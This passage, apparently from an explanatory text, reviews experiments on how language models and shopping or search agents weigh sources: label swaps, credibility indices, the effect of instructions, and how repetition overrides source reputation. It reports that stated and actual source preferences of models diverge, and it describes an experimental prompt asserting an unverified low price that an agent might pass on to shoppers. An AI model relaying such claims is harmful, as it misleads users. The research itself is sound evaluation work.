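An agent that answers questions instead has to decide which source to believe when two contradict each other. There are no requirements to match, so the measurement needs another way to make the two options equal.

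Schuster and colleagues did this with the contradictory tables described earlier. They made 7,440 pairs of tables from 373 fictional entities by altering one entry at a time, such as changing a date of birth by up to a year or a budget by up to 20%. When the tables had no sources, the 13 open models chose the altered value between 49% and 54% of the time, so neither version had much of an advantage.

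The invented government agencies had names like "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", and social-media users had names like "@GrantedMortal7505". Newspaper names combined a common pattern, such as "The … Herald", with a fictional place, and private individuals' names combined a common first name and surname.

They then asked each model a question about the disputed fact, with the two values as answers A and B, and recorded the probability that the model assigned to each letter. Their measure is the change in that probability when the sources appear:

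source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives a 58% probability to the date of birth in the first table when neither table has a source. This may only be because the model tends to favour whatever comes first. When the first table's source is a civil registry and the second's is a social-media user, the probability rises to 70%. The source preference is 70 − 58 = 12 percentage points in favour of the registry. Subtracting removes most of the tendency to favour the first table, because that tendency affects both numbers.

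Schuster and colleagues also tested every pair in the reverse order and averaged the results. Averaging doesn't fully correct for models that almost always choose the first answer, because their probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that the source can change them only slightly. Models with a stronger position bias tended to show weaker source preferences, with a rank correlation of −0.4, so the measure probably understates those models' preferences.

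Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both private individuals and social-media users. No model's preferences were circular, as they would be if it preferred governments to newspapers, newspapers to individuals, and individuals to governments. The overall ranking stayed the same when the answer letters or the wording of the instruction changed. It also stayed the same when the prompt drew less attention to the sources, although only eight of the 13 models kept exactly the same individual ranking in that version. These results apply when each claim appears once, since repeating a claim can overturn the order.

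A ranking omits the size of the gaps between sources. For Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, naming a government source for one table and no source for the other moved the probability by 29.6 points. When the other table came from a social-media user, naming the government source moved it by 3.4 points. For this model, whether a table had a source mattered much more than the type of source.

Schuster and colleagues ran a control worth copying. All the models preferred newspapers with a large circulation to those with a small one, but they might have been responding to any large number next to a name. When the researchers presented the same numbers as article IDs, the preference disappeared, so the models were using the numbers as a sign of popularity.

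### Real or invented sources, probabilities or choices

Tests with invented sources measure only how a model treats a type of source, so they cannot show whether an agent avoids Expedia in particular. That depends on what the model has learned about Expedia. Tests with real sources capture the effect of this learned reputation, which is what most developers want to measure. In a live search, though, real sources also differ in what they offer.

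Khan and colleagues compromised by attaching real names to equivalent content. For each pair of academic papers, they had a language model write two paraphrases of the same title and abstract. Language models tend to prefer text written by a language model, so comparing an original with a paraphrase would have mixed that preference with the preference for a source. This method suits a developer who already knows which sources matter. The search-based method is better for discovering unexpected preferences and estimating how often they affect what users receive.

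The studies also differ in what they record. A probability, like the answer scores that Yu and colleagues recorded, can show a shift too small to change the answer, such as the rise from 58% to 70% in the example above.

Probabilities cannot always be read, because many commercial models do not make them available. Schuster and colleagues also required the model to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, and they acknowledge that other ways of testing could give different results. In one variation, they added the answer "Can't be answered". Most models seldom chose it, even though nothing in the tables could settle the question, and 11 of the 13 still produced the same ranking of sources.

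Song and colleagues recorded the agents' actual selections, which is closer to how people use agents. A sensible approach is to use probabilities to find which interventions have any effect, and then confirm the effect on real choices, since users receive only the choices.

### Why asking the model is not enough

It would be much easier to ask a model which of two sources it considers more credible. Schuster and colleagues tried this with 15 contrasts, such as government against newspaper or older person against younger person. For each contrast, they used 1,000 pairs of names in both orders, with 20 wordings of the question. They then compared the answers with the preferences the same models had shown when resolving conflicts.

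With 13 models, this gave 195 comparisons. In 139 of them, the stated preference was in the same direction as the observed one but significantly stronger. In 38, about one in five, the model had a significant preference in one direction when resolving conflicts and in the opposite direction when asked directly. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, for example, sided with younger people over older ones in the conflicts, but named the older person as more credible when asked.

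The models also agreed more with each other in their stated preferences than in their behaviour. On a scale where 1 means that all models rank the sources identically, agreement was 0.59 in the conflicts and 0.77 in the stated answers. The reversals were mostly in models whose behaviour had been unusual, so an auditor who surveyed only stated preferences would have missed the models they might most want to find.

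Khan and colleagues found similar gaps with real sources. They asked models to choose between two outlets, and separately to choose between two equivalent articles from those outlets. The two rankings agreed much more closely for some models and sets of sources than for others. In one test, they replaced each news outlet's name with its number of followers on X. GPT-4.1-Mini tended to favour outlets with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher numbers when choosing between articles. But models consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite them, both when asked directly and when choosing between articles.

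One possible reason for the difference is that a question about credibility elicits a general opinion of the source, while in a real task the source is one detail among many. The model may also draw on other associations with the name during the task. Whatever the cause, a stated preference is a poor baseline for an intervention, because an instruction could change what a model says about Expedia without changing how often it selects a hotel there.

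Direct questions are still useful for screening because they take little effort and most of the stated preferences in Schuster and colleagues' test had the right direction. A developer with hundreds of possible source pairs could ask about all of them, then measure the strongest candidates in the agent's actual task. It would be wise to measure some randomly chosen pairs too, since one in five stated preferences was reversed.

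## Isolating the effect of the source label

Matched items can still differ in ways that matter to an agent. One pair in Song and colleagues' shopping tests was two round grey-and-beige rugs, one under eBay's address and the other under Home Depot's. The eBay text was mostly a string of fields, such as the rug's condition and item number, while the Home Depot text described the fibres and the backing. The agent picked the Home Depot rug. In its reasoning, it cited the size and colour details in the listing, but also the site itself, because it considered Home Depot more likely to show a clear price.

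Either could explain the choice. Collecting more pairs like this one would not show which explanation is right, because Home Depot's listings may be better written in every search. Song and colleagues therefore changed the source information.

### Hiding the source and restoring it

Song and colleagues took the saved pages of results from their main study and prepared three versions of each:

- **Hidden:** no web addresses, and the words "the website" in place of an item's source wherever its title or snippet named it.
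- **Address only:** the web addresses back in place, with the names in the text still masked.
- **Original:** the page as the search engine returned it.

The agent's search query and earlier reasoning stayed the same in all three. The researchers ran every list in all its rotations on 11 of the 12 models, leaving out Gemini-3.7-Flash because of its cost. They then compared the preference scores, which estimate how strongly a model prefers a source to an average one.

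Restoring the addresses and names raised the scores of favoured sources by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of avoided sources by 5.9. In nine of the eleven models, restoring the address alone produced over 80% of the widening of the score gap between the two groups. Names in the text may still matter, because they were restored only after the agent could already identify the source from the address, and no version included names without addresses.

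Luck in the selection of favoured sources can't explain much of the change. Song and colleagues used the original runs to decide which sources were favoured, so some may have qualified partly by luck, and their scores would then fall in any new set of runs. But most of the change occurred between the hidden and address-only versions, which both used new runs. A more serious complication is that the researchers restored the full address, which may contain more than the site's name. If an address includes the name of the hotel or product, some of the effect could come from that.

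A good deal of the preference probably survived the hiding. Hiding removed only about 6 points on average, against median scores of +15 and −18 for the most common favoured and avoided sources. (The comparison is rough, because the averages also include less common sources.)

The preference that remains after masking may have nothing to do with the source. If Home Depot writes fuller descriptions, an agent that has never heard of Home Depot will still pick its rugs more often. But an agent may also recognise a site without its name. A snippet that reads "Condition. New with tags; Quantity. 1 available" looks like eBay to anyone who has used it. The 6 points are therefore not a reliable measure of the source's full effect, nor is the remainder a reliable measure of item quality. A developer could check the masking by asking the model to guess the site from the masked text. If it guesses correctly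 much more often than chance, the text still reveals the source.

### Exchanging the labels

A swap avoids this problem because it compares each item with itself under a different label. For each request, Song and colleagues chose a matched pair of items, one from a source the model favoured and one from a source it avoided. They masked the names in the text and showed only a bare address, such as "https://ebay.com/", under each item. The agent had to pick exactly one item. They showed it each pair four times, in both orders with the original labels and in both orders with the labels exchanged.

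In an invented example, hotel X comes from Booking.com, which the agent favours, and hotel Y comes from Expedia, which it avoids.

| Labels | Listed first | Listed second | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | X (Booking.com) | Y (Expedia) | X |
| Original | Y (Expedia) | X (Booking.com) | X |
| Exchanged | X (Expedia) | Y (Booking.com) | X |
| Exchanged | Y (Booking.com) | X (Expedia) | Y |

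The agent picked the hotel labelled Booking.com in three of the four cells and the one labelled Expedia in one, so the label effect is 75 − 25 = 50 points. The effect is also 50 points for each hotel separately. The agent picked X in both cells where it was labelled Booking.com and in one of the two where it was labelled Expedia. It picked Y in one of the two cells where it was labelled Booking.com and in neither where it was labelled Expedia.

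This agent seems to prefer hotel X, and picks Y only when Y has the favoured label and is listed first. But neither a preference for one hotel nor a tendency to pick the first result can create a label effect, because an agent that always picked X, or always picked the first result, would pick each label twice and score zero. An agent that chose only by label would score 100.

The effect was positive for all 12 models in all three domains. It ranged from +19.2 to +64.7 points in shopping, from +2.5 to +24.1 in accommodation and from +8.8 to +21.4 for academic papers. Llama-4-Maverick showed the largest effect, picking the product with the favoured label 82% of the time.

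Three of the 36 effects were not statistically significant, all of them in accommodation. Llama-4-Scout's effect was +2.5 points on 61 pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B's was +4.1 on 159. Gemini-3.7-Flash's was +13.3, larger than six of the nine significant effects for accommodation. Its lack of significance has more to do with the small sample, only 15 pairs, than with the model.

The label effects in accommodation were modest, even though the preference scores there were at least as extreme as in shopping. Llama-4-Scout scored Facebook at −31 for accommodation and −19 for shopping, yet its label effect was +2.5 points in accommodation and +48.8 in shopping. The most likely explanation is that hotel pages from different kinds of site read very differently even without the site names, so more of the preference comes from the text. A developer who looked only at the preference scores would overestimate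 the effect of changing how the agent treats the names of travel sites.

Points from the swap and points in a preference score are not interchangeable, though. In the swap, the agent had to choose between two items of similar quality, which gives a label more chance to decide the choice, whereas in the main study it could select both or neither.

Three features of the swap limit what can be concluded from the results. Each model saw pairs drawn from its own favoured and avoided sources, so part of the difference between models comes from the pairs themselves. The avoided sources in shopping also included YouTube and Facebook, which are not mainly shops, so a developer interested in competition between shops should use only pairs of shops. Finally, because the swap changes both labels at once, it cannot distinguish an agent that favours Booking.com from one that avoids Expedia. Adding an invented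 booking site as a third label would separate the two effects.

### Swapping the outlets of real news stories

Khan and colleagues applied a similar swap to news. They collected articles on 3,855 events from AllSides.com, a site that shows left, centre and right coverage side by side. For each event, the model read one article from each group and chose one of the three. The researchers hid the outlets' names in one condition and showed them in another. In three more, they swapped the names between groups, for example putting the left-leaning outlet's name on the right-leaning outlet's article and vice versa. They also balanced the order of the articles.

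These were real articles that differed in wording and content, so a fair model would not necessarily choose each side a third of the time. Isolating the label's effect requires comparing the same articles under different labels. Exchanging the labels noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Most models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they would pick a right-leaning outlet's article when it carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. The smaller models in a family chose more evenly.

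Khan and colleagues conclude that source preferences add to an existing skew against right-leaning articles, which implies that the text also contributes. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) attribute the skew more fully to the outlet. They studied the citations that language models attach to their answers, using 2024 news articles labeled left- or right-leaning. The models cited left-leaning outlets at notably higher rates than conventional retrieval systems did. In controlled experiments, the cause was a preference for outlets the models identified as left-leaning, not for left-leaning content.

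Dai and colleagues also found a plausible reason. The models could recognise an outlet's political orientation almost perfectly from its name, but struggled to infer it from an article's text. A model can hardly favour a slant it does not detect. It could still respond to something correlated with slant, such as house style, which may be why some of the skew in Khan and colleagues' test did not depend on the label.

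Both results could reflect the outlets' reputations rather than their politics. The models' choices among the AllSides articles followed the trust rankings that Khan and colleagues had measured separately. If a model favors Reuters over Breitbart because of its reputation for reliability, swapping their names will change the model's choices even if it has no political preference. Separating the effects of politics and reputation would require comparing left- and right-leaning outlets with similar ratings for factual reporting.

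### Setting the source against the evidence

A swap measures the effect of a label when the items are about equally good. To find out how good an item has to be to overcome an unfavourable label, experimenters also have to vary the item's quality.

Liao and Cao isolated the effect of the source label with their screenshots of news articles. They wrote two versions of each of six articles, with the same facts and almost the same length. One version named its sources and referred to public records, and the other used anonymous sources and sensational wording. They put each version under the name of each of the four respected outlets and four tabloids, which gave 96 screenshots, and again recorded the model's credibility score in log-odds.

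| | Well sourced | Poorly sourced | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respected outlets | +4.87 | +1.58 | +3.23 |
| Tabloids | −1.00 | −4.21 | −2.61 |
| Average | +1.94 | −1.32 | |

Moving from a tabloid to a respected outlet raised the log-odds by about 5.83 (the sum of 3.23 and 2.61 before rounding). Moving from poor to good sourcing raised them by 3.25. The outlet effect was 1.79 times the sourcing effect, with a 95% interval from 1.41 to 2.36.

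Liao and Cao call this ratio the Source-Override Index. In general form, they fit the equation

log-odds = b₀ + b(cue) × [trusted version of the cue] + b(evidence) × [well sourced]

where each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. The index is the size of b(cue) divided by the size of b(evidence). Above 1, the cue moves the judgment more than the evidence does.

Better sourcing added 3.29 for respected outlets and 3.21 for tabloids, so the model gave evidence about the same weight for both. But tabloids started so far behind that a well-sourced tabloid article still ended up below a poorly sourced article from a respected outlet.

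The exact figure of 1.79 depends on the scale and on which outlets and articles the researchers chose. Converted to probabilities, the four cells are about 99%, 83%, 27% and 1%, and the ratio of the two effects rises to about 3.7. With neutral articles, the *Daily Mail* led *The Sun* by 2.14 in log-odds, less than the 3.25 gained from good sourcing, so the evidence would probably matter more than the outlet in a choice between those two. Page layout may also have contributed to the outlet's effect, because every respected outlet appeared on a broadsheet layout and every tabloid on a tabloid layout. Without any masthead, the broadsheet layout scored about 1 point higher. Subtracting that from the outlet's effect leaves an index of about 1.5, which is still above 1.

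### Cues that should not matter as much

A high index for outlets invites two objections. Perhaps the model marks up any page that contains a trustworthy-looking detail, or perhaps the difference in sourcing was too faint for it to notice. Either way, other cues should produce a high index too. Liao and Cao therefore repeated the test with four further contrasts, keeping the masthead generic:

- **Web address:** nytimes.com or infowars.com in the browser bar.
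- **Byline:** the well-known journalist Bob Woodward or "a contributor".
- **Layout:** a broadsheet page or a social-media page.
- **Authority in the text:** a named expert who had reviewed public records or an anonymous "person familiar with the matter".

| Cue | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | InternVL3-14B | LLaVA-OV-7B | SmolVLM-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
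| Outlet | 3.44 | 1.79 | 1.27 | 1.64 | 1.34 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Web address | 1.93 | 1.49 | 0.24 | 1.33 | 3.13 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Byline | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Layout | 0.37 | 0.28 | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Authority in text | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Bylines and in-text authority had little effect in most models, which answers both objections. The models did not favor every sign of authority, and the difference in sourcing was large enough to outweigh a famous journalist's name. Layout is a less convincing control because its index was 1.12 in InternVL3-2B and 0.94 in LLaVA-OV-7B, so a test on small models has to keep the layout fixed.

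However, the two tests did not use equally strong contrasts. The address test compared a leading newspaper with InfoWars, a site notorious for conspiracy theories, while the byline test compared a celebrated reporter with someone unknown. A journalist with a record of inventing stories would have made a fairer counterpart to InfoWars. Information about an author can matter in other settings. AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed*, a press release about research by Germani and Spitale, reports that even an author's nationality can bias a model's evaluation of a text.

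Because the index is a ratio, comparing models by it alone can mislead. A model that hardly responds to evidence can have a high index even if the outlet affects it only slightly. Reports should therefore give the effects of both the outlet and the evidence alongside the index.

Liao and Cao measured judgments of credibility, not choices. The same design would work for a shopping agent choosing between two products. One product would have an extra feature that the user asked for, and the experimenter would show that product under each shop's name in turn. This would directly test whether the name makes agents pick worse items, which the comparisons in real search results could only suggest.

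### One source, several labels

All these tests assume that the model knows which source the label refers to, but sometimes it does not. GPT-4.1-Nano's preference for Associated Press Fact Check fell from 80% under its name to 53% under its X handle, "@apfactcheck", and Khan and colleagues attribute this drop to the model's failure to recognize the source. The preference was 51% with the address of the source's X page, but there was no such drop with the address of its own website.

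The model probably failed to connect "apfactcheck" with the Associated Press. It might also have had a reason to trust social-media posts less than published articles, but the researchers compared handles with other handles, so a general distrust of social media would have affected every outlet and largely cancelled out. Most outlets fared better, and rankings by name and by handle were closely correlated in the larger GPT-4.1-Mini, particularly where the handle resembled the name.

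This kind of failure can make an intervention look successful. If a developer replaced outlet names with handles, the label effect for Associated Press Fact Check would shrink even though the model's preference for the organisation had not changed.

Different versions of a label may affect a model's answer by different amounts, even when the model recognises all of them. Liao and Cao tested some screenshots with the outlet's name in plain type and others with only its logo. The *National Enquirer*'s log-odds of a "yes" were −4.59 by name and −1.08 by logo, or probabilities of about 1% and 25%. The *New York Times* scored higher than the BBC by name, but the BBC scored 1.16 higher by logo. An auditor who tested only names would get the order of these two outlets wrong for an agent that identifies them by their logos.

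## Shifting the preference with instructions and added information

Instructions are the easiest intervention to try and the only one many users have, but published results conflict. In one experiment, telling models to ignore the source did almost nothing, while in another, a similar instruction removed most of the source's effect. The difference may depend partly on whether the instruction also tells the model what to use instead.

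### Forbidding a preference or naming a criterion

Khan and colleagues repeated their AllSides news test with the outlets' names visible and a prompt telling the model not to favour any particular news source. The instruction barely changed the models' choices among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles, when it should have brought them closer to the choices made with the names hidden. Sometimes the share going to left-leaning and centrist outlets rose. The researchers take this as a reason to doubt the common practice of telling a model not to be biased.

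The same team shifted models' choices much more by telling them what to look for. The models chose between sellers of the same product on Amazon, with or without an instruction to prioritise price or delivery time. Telling GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price raised how often it chose the cheapest seller from 48.4% to 70%. Telling it to prioritise speed raised how often it chose the fastest seller from 53.9% to 69.3%, though price influenced its choices less. In log-odds, these gains are 0.91 and 0.66.

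Khan and colleagues see no conflict between their two results. The news instruction was to set aside a preference the model already had, while the seller instructions gave it a new one to follow. The seller test was also easier because few of these sellers are widely known, so there was little reputation to overcome. It shows that a model will apply a stated criterion when the options differ on it, but not that the criterion will outweigh a famous source's reputation.

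Liao and Cao told their model to weigh only the evidence in the article and ignore which outlet had published it, then repeated the experiment that paired both respected outlets and tabloids with good and poor sourcing. All figures except the index are in log-odds.

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a poorly sourced article from a respected outlet | +1.58 | −6.67 |
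| Lead of respected outlets over tabloids when both are poorly sourced | 5.79 | 0.65 |
| Gain from good sourcing | 3.29 | 8.02 |
| Source-Override Index | 1.79 | 0.05 |

After the instruction, the respected outlet's lead fell by 89%. The chance that a poorly sourced article from the outlet would be called credible fell from 83% to about 0.1%.

The model also responded more than twice as strongly to the sourcing. One explanation is that the instruction led it to treat the credibility question as a question about citations. The original question was whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source", and the outlet's name is an obvious clue to that. When Liao and Cao asked instead whether the article cited specific sources, articles from respected outlets scored +2.17 if well sourced and −7.27 if poorly sourced. The credibility scores under the instruction work out at about +1.35 and −6.67,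 which are close enough to suggest that the model was answering a similar question.

A developer may want that, but citations are easy to invent, and an agent that looks only at the text cannot tell a real public record from a made-up one. The outlet's history of accuracy is some evidence of whether the record is real, and this instruction tells the model to ignore it.

### Why the two news experiments might disagree

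The two experiments differ in several ways at once, and any of them could explain the gap.

**Model.** Khan and colleagues tested twelve language models that read text, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Liao and Cao report the instruction's effect for a single model that reads images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The two Qwen models belong to the same family, so they can be compared fairly directly.

**Wording.** The news-choice instruction only prohibited something, while the screenshot instruction also told the model to use the evidence. Small changes in wording can matter too. Liao and Cao tried four other versions of their credibility question, such as asking whether the source was reliable or factual. None of these told the model to ignore anything, yet the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring outlets fell from 10.92 to between 3.30 and 4.58, a drop of 58% to 70%. Almost any change to the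 prompt might therefore have produced some of the 89% reduction. The stronger response to sourcing is harder to explain that way.

The screenshots came in well-sourced and poorly sourced versions, so a model told to judge the evidence had a large difference in sourcing to judge. The AllSides articles were professional reports of the same event. If three articles are about equally well sourced, telling a model to use the evidence will not determine which one it should choose.

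A preference that looks small in ratings can still determine which source a model chooses. Suppose a model chooses between two equally well-sourced articles, one labeled as coming from a respected outlet and the other from a tabloid, and the log-odds of choosing one equal the difference between their credibility scores. If the respected outlet led by 0.65, the model would choose it 66% of the time and the tabloid 34%, a label effect of about 31 points. If the model always chose the higher-scoring article, it would choose the respected outlet every time. An instruction could therefore remove 89% of the gap in ratings and still leave an easily visible preference in choices.

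Separating these explanations requires running both tasks on the same models and articles. Each article would appear under a respected name and a tabloid name, in a well-sourced and a poorly sourced version. The model would rate the articles one at a time and also choose between them in pairs. It would do this under five prompts:

- the original prompt
- the original prompt plus a placebo sentence, such as a reminder about the format of the answer
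- an instruction not to favour any outlet
- an instruction to judge the article by its evidence
- an instruction to judge the evidence and ignore the outlet

If wording is the explanation, the two instructions that mention evidence will reduce the label effect in both tasks, and the bare prohibition will not. If the form of the answer matters more, every instruction will look more effective in ratings than in choices. Pairs of equally sourced articles would show whether an instruction works only when the evidence differs. An instruction's own effect is the drop it produces minus any drop under the placebo sentence. Giving the same articles to a text model and an image model would test whether the type of model matters.

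### Supplying a missing price

Sometimes an agent relies on the source because the search result lacks information it needs. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, a shopper wanted machine-washable *Star Wars* shirts in baby blue for under $50. The eBay and Walmart listings both included the words "machine washable", but neither included "baby blue" or a price. The agent chose Walmart's because of "typical Walmart pricing".

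A model's written reasoning may not describe what actually determined its choice, so Song and colleagues tested the explanation by experiment. They took pairs of products that met the same requirements, one from a shop the model favoured and one from a shop it avoided. The agent saw each pair in both orders and had to pick one product. The researchers then made three changes, each on its own:

- They added the same price, within the shopper's limit, to both products.
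- They wrote in the system prompt that the source's web address "has no relation whatsoever to the product's price".
- They wrote in the system prompt that the avoided shop was usually cheap.

The table shows how often each model picked the favoured shop's product, with the change in log-odds in brackets.

| Model | No change | Same price added | Source said to be unrelated to price | Other shop said to be cheap |
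|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% (−0.18) | 67.7% (−0.05) | 51.7% (−0.72) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% (−1.05) | 96.7% (+0.28) | 83.2% (−1.50) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 66.2% (−0.98) | 83.3% (−0.04) | 76.5% (−0.47) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% (−0.60) | 97.7% (+0.46) | 73.9% (−2.25) |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 59.3% (−1.58) | 87.5% (−0.01) | 75.8% (−0.81) |

Adding the price weakened the preference in every model, by 2.8 to 28.3 percentage points. This supports the idea that the models had been using the shop's name to guess the price. But the test had no placebo, and adding an identical line to two listings makes them more alike, which might weaken the preference on its own. A developer repeating the test could add an equally long line unrelated to the request, such as a delivery notice, to both listings and see whether the preference falls by less.

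Even with the price included, the models still picked the favoured shop's product in 59% to 94% of pairs. Other details may have been missing, just as baby blue went unmentioned in the *Star Wars* example, and the favoured shop's product may sometimes have had the better description.

The statement that the source had nothing to do with price changed the rates by at most 1.3 points. Like the instruction not to favour any news source, it removed one reason for choosing without supplying another, and the agent still had to choose. It was also hard to believe, because a shop's name does carry some information about its prices. Finally, a model might not connect the statement's phrase "tagged source URL" with the shop's reputation. The experiment cannot separate these possible explanations.

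The preference rose slightly for Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-4-Maverick. Qwen's rise of 1.3 points may rest on very few choices, even though it is 0.46 in log-odds. The earlier label swap used 151 shopping pairs for this model. If this test used the same number, each shown in two orders, 1.3 points would be about four choices out of 302.

### Comparing the sizes of the shifts

Telling the agent that the other shop was cheap lowered the preference by 7.4 to 22.5 points. Which models responded most depends on the scale. GPT-5.4-nano went from 68.8% to 51.7%, a fall of 17.1 points, and Llama-4-Maverick fell by 12.5 points, from 95.7% to 83.2%. In log-odds the order is reversed:

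- **GPT-5.4-nano:** ln(0.688/0.312) = 0.79 before and ln(0.517/0.483) = 0.07 after, a change of 0.72.
- **Llama-4-Maverick:** ln(0.957/0.043) = 3.10 before and ln(0.832/0.168) = 1.60 after, a change of 1.50.

The avoided shop gained about 17 sales per 100 pairs from GPT-5.4-nano and 12 or 13 from Llama-4-Maverick. But the odds changed proportionally more for Llama-4-Maverick, which went from favouring the other shop by about 22 to 1 to about 5 to 1, while GPT-5.4-nano went from about 2.2 to 1 to nearly even.

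The instruction brought GPT-5.4-nano almost exactly to 50%, but 50% is only roughly neutral in this design. Song and colleagues describe reversing the order of the products in the price experiment but, unlike in the label swap, not exchanging their labels, so better descriptions could still favour one shop.

The label swap allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. In that test, GPT-5.4-nano picked the product with the favoured label 59.6% of the time, averaged over the original and exchanged labels. Suppose the price experiment used the same pairs. The rate with the original labels was 68.8%, so the rate with exchanged labels would have to be 50.4% to give that average. The favoured shop's products would then be picked 68.8% of the time under their own label and 49.6% under the avoided shop's label. The midpoint is about 59%. If the midpoint is neutral, the instruction overshot by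 7 or 8 points, and GPT-5.4-nano ended up favouring the shop it used to avoid.

The pairs may have been different, so the estimate is only an illustration. Swapping the labels while keeping the instruction would settle the question.

The models also differed in which change affected them more. The two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1-8B and Tulu-3-8B, responded more to the added price, while the other three responded more to a statement that the avoided shop was cheap. Five models are too few to show that size explains this, particularly as Tulu-3-8B is a further-trained version of a Llama 3.1 model. A developer therefore can't assume that the remedy that works better for one model will also work better for another.

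### The trouble with a useful falsehood

The more effective of the two instructions contains a claim that may be false. Song and colleagues inserted the name of whichever shop the model avoided into the sentence "Usually, {retailer} serves cheap price product". The procedure doesn't check whether the shop is cheap. If it is expensive, a shopper with a $50 limit may end up with an $80 product because the developer wanted a more even split between shops. An agent that explains its choices may also repeat the claim to the shopper.

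Song and colleagues also acknowledge that the instruction counteracts the preference without removing its cause, and that whoever writes it has to know which source the model avoids. Since GPT-5.4-nano avoids eBay and GPT-5.6-Luna favours it, a sentence praising eBay's prices would correct the first model's preference but strengthen the second's. The sentence also addresses only price, so it may not help a shopper who cares about delivery or returns.

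Finding the real price avoids these problems. The agents in the main study could not open product pages, and their system prompt told them to leave the price limit out of the search query. An agent that can open both pages has less need to guess the price. If the price is still unavailable, the developer could tell the agent to treat it as unknown and tell the shopper so. That is more honest than either tested sentence, but the developer would have to measure its effect on the preference.

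Accurate information about a source might also help, especially when the model has never encountered the source. Khan and colleagues suggest showing credentials. In their tests, models consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, so printing that figure beside an obscure but well-cited journal could make models favour it more. Other credentials were less dependable. Models often treated news outlets differently depending on whether the description gave an outlet's age or the equivalent founding year. A developer who adds a credential should test the exact wording the agent will see.

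### Repeating a claim

Information that adds nothing new can also shift a preference. Schuster and colleagues used their contradictory tables to test government agencies, which the models tended to favour, against social-media users. They then strengthened the social-media side in three ways and measured the average change in preference across 13 models.

| Presentation of the social-media claim | Copies of the table | Users named | Average change in preference |
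|---|---|---|---|
| One table attributed to two users | 1 | 2 | 6.2 points |
| The same table twice, from one user | 2 | 1 | 30.0 points |
| The same table twice, from two users | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |

When two people supported the social-media claim in a single table, all the models still preferred the government's claim. When the table appeared twice, all of them switched to the social-media claim. Whether the second copy came from a new person made little difference. Attributing the two copies to two users instead of one raised the change only from 30.0 to 33.9 points, whereas giving two users separate tables instead of a shared one raised it from 6.2 to 33.9.

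Models should weigh the evidence in nearly the opposite way. A second person who agrees may have found the information independently, which makes the claim more likely to be true, whereas a second copy from the same person adds nothing. An experimenter who used only the two-user, two-table version would probably conclude that models follow the majority, but the other two versions show that they mostly respond to repeated text.

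Repeating a claim could even outweigh its lack of a source. When each table appeared once, every model preferred the one with a named source to the one marked as having no source. When the researchers repeated the table without a source, most models switched to it. Repetition had a stronger effect when neither table had a source, so the named sources retained some influence.

Schuster and colleagues compare this with the illusory truth effect in people, who tend to rate a statement as more accurate if they have encountered it before. They also point to the risk of disinformation, since someone without a trusted name can publish the same claim many times. Repetition is common in ordinary search results too, because news sites publish the same agency report and booking sites copy the same hotel description.

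Repetition also complicates experiments with added information. If a developer adds a sentence to only one of two listings, and that sentence repeats a detail already there, the experiment may be measuring the effect of repetition. Adding the same line to both listings, as in the price experiment, keeps the amount of added text equal.

### Why telling the model to disregard repetition falls short

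Schuster and colleagues next told the models to identify which sources supported each answer and assess their credibility before deciding. They also told them, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." In the Qwen models, these instructions moved the preference back towards the government source. They worked better when one user repeated a table than when the copies came from two different users, which fits the wording, since two people agreeing is more than simple repetition. In most cases, though, the instructions did not fully restore the original ranking of sources.

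The size of the repetition effect may be one reason. For Gemma-3-4B, the government's advantage over a social-media user was 3.4 points when each claim appeared once. Repeating the user's claim shifted the preference by 33.2 points, which gave that claim a lead of about 30 points. An instruction would have to cancel 90% of the repetition effect to bring the two sources level. If it cancelled half, the model would still prefer the repeated claim.

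The format of the test may also be a factor. The instruction describes a procedure with several steps, but the researchers read the model's answer from the probabilities of single letters, with no written reasoning beforehand. Listing the sources on each side first might help the model detect that two tables had the same author. Writing out the repeated claim again might also increase its effect on the answer. Testing the same instruction with and without written reasoning would show which happens.

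A developer can also deal with repetition before the text reaches the model. Merging identical passages into a single entry that names every source may help, because models shown one table attributed to two users kept their preference for the government and could still see who agreed. Schuster and colleagues note that removing duplicates would have solved the problem in their simple setting but is harder in realistic systems, where copies are rarely exact. They also warn against removing duplicates without regard to the source, since it matters which version survives. Developers can also train a model to resist repetition. In Schuster and colleagues' tests, combining training with an instruction reduced the effect of repetition much more than the instruction alone.

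### From fixed pages to live searches

In all these instruction experiments, the researchers decided what the model saw. An agent that runs its own searches can respond to an instruction in more ways. If it is told to prioritise price, it might add "cheap" to its query and get results from different shops. If it is told to ignore the source, it might select more items or search again. Any of these would change which sources reach the user, even if the agent's preference between two given items stayed the same.

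A developer can use two tests to tell whether an instruction changes an agent's source preference or only how it searches. In the first, the agent receives the same saved pages of results with and without the instruction, and the developer swaps the source labels to measure the preference. In the second, the agent searches freely, and the developer counts what users would receive. If only the free-search results change, the instruction has changed how the agent searches but not its source preference.

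## Shifting the preference by training

Unlike an instruction, training has a lasting effect on the model. It can remove a source preference or create one the developer never intended.

### What one training pair does

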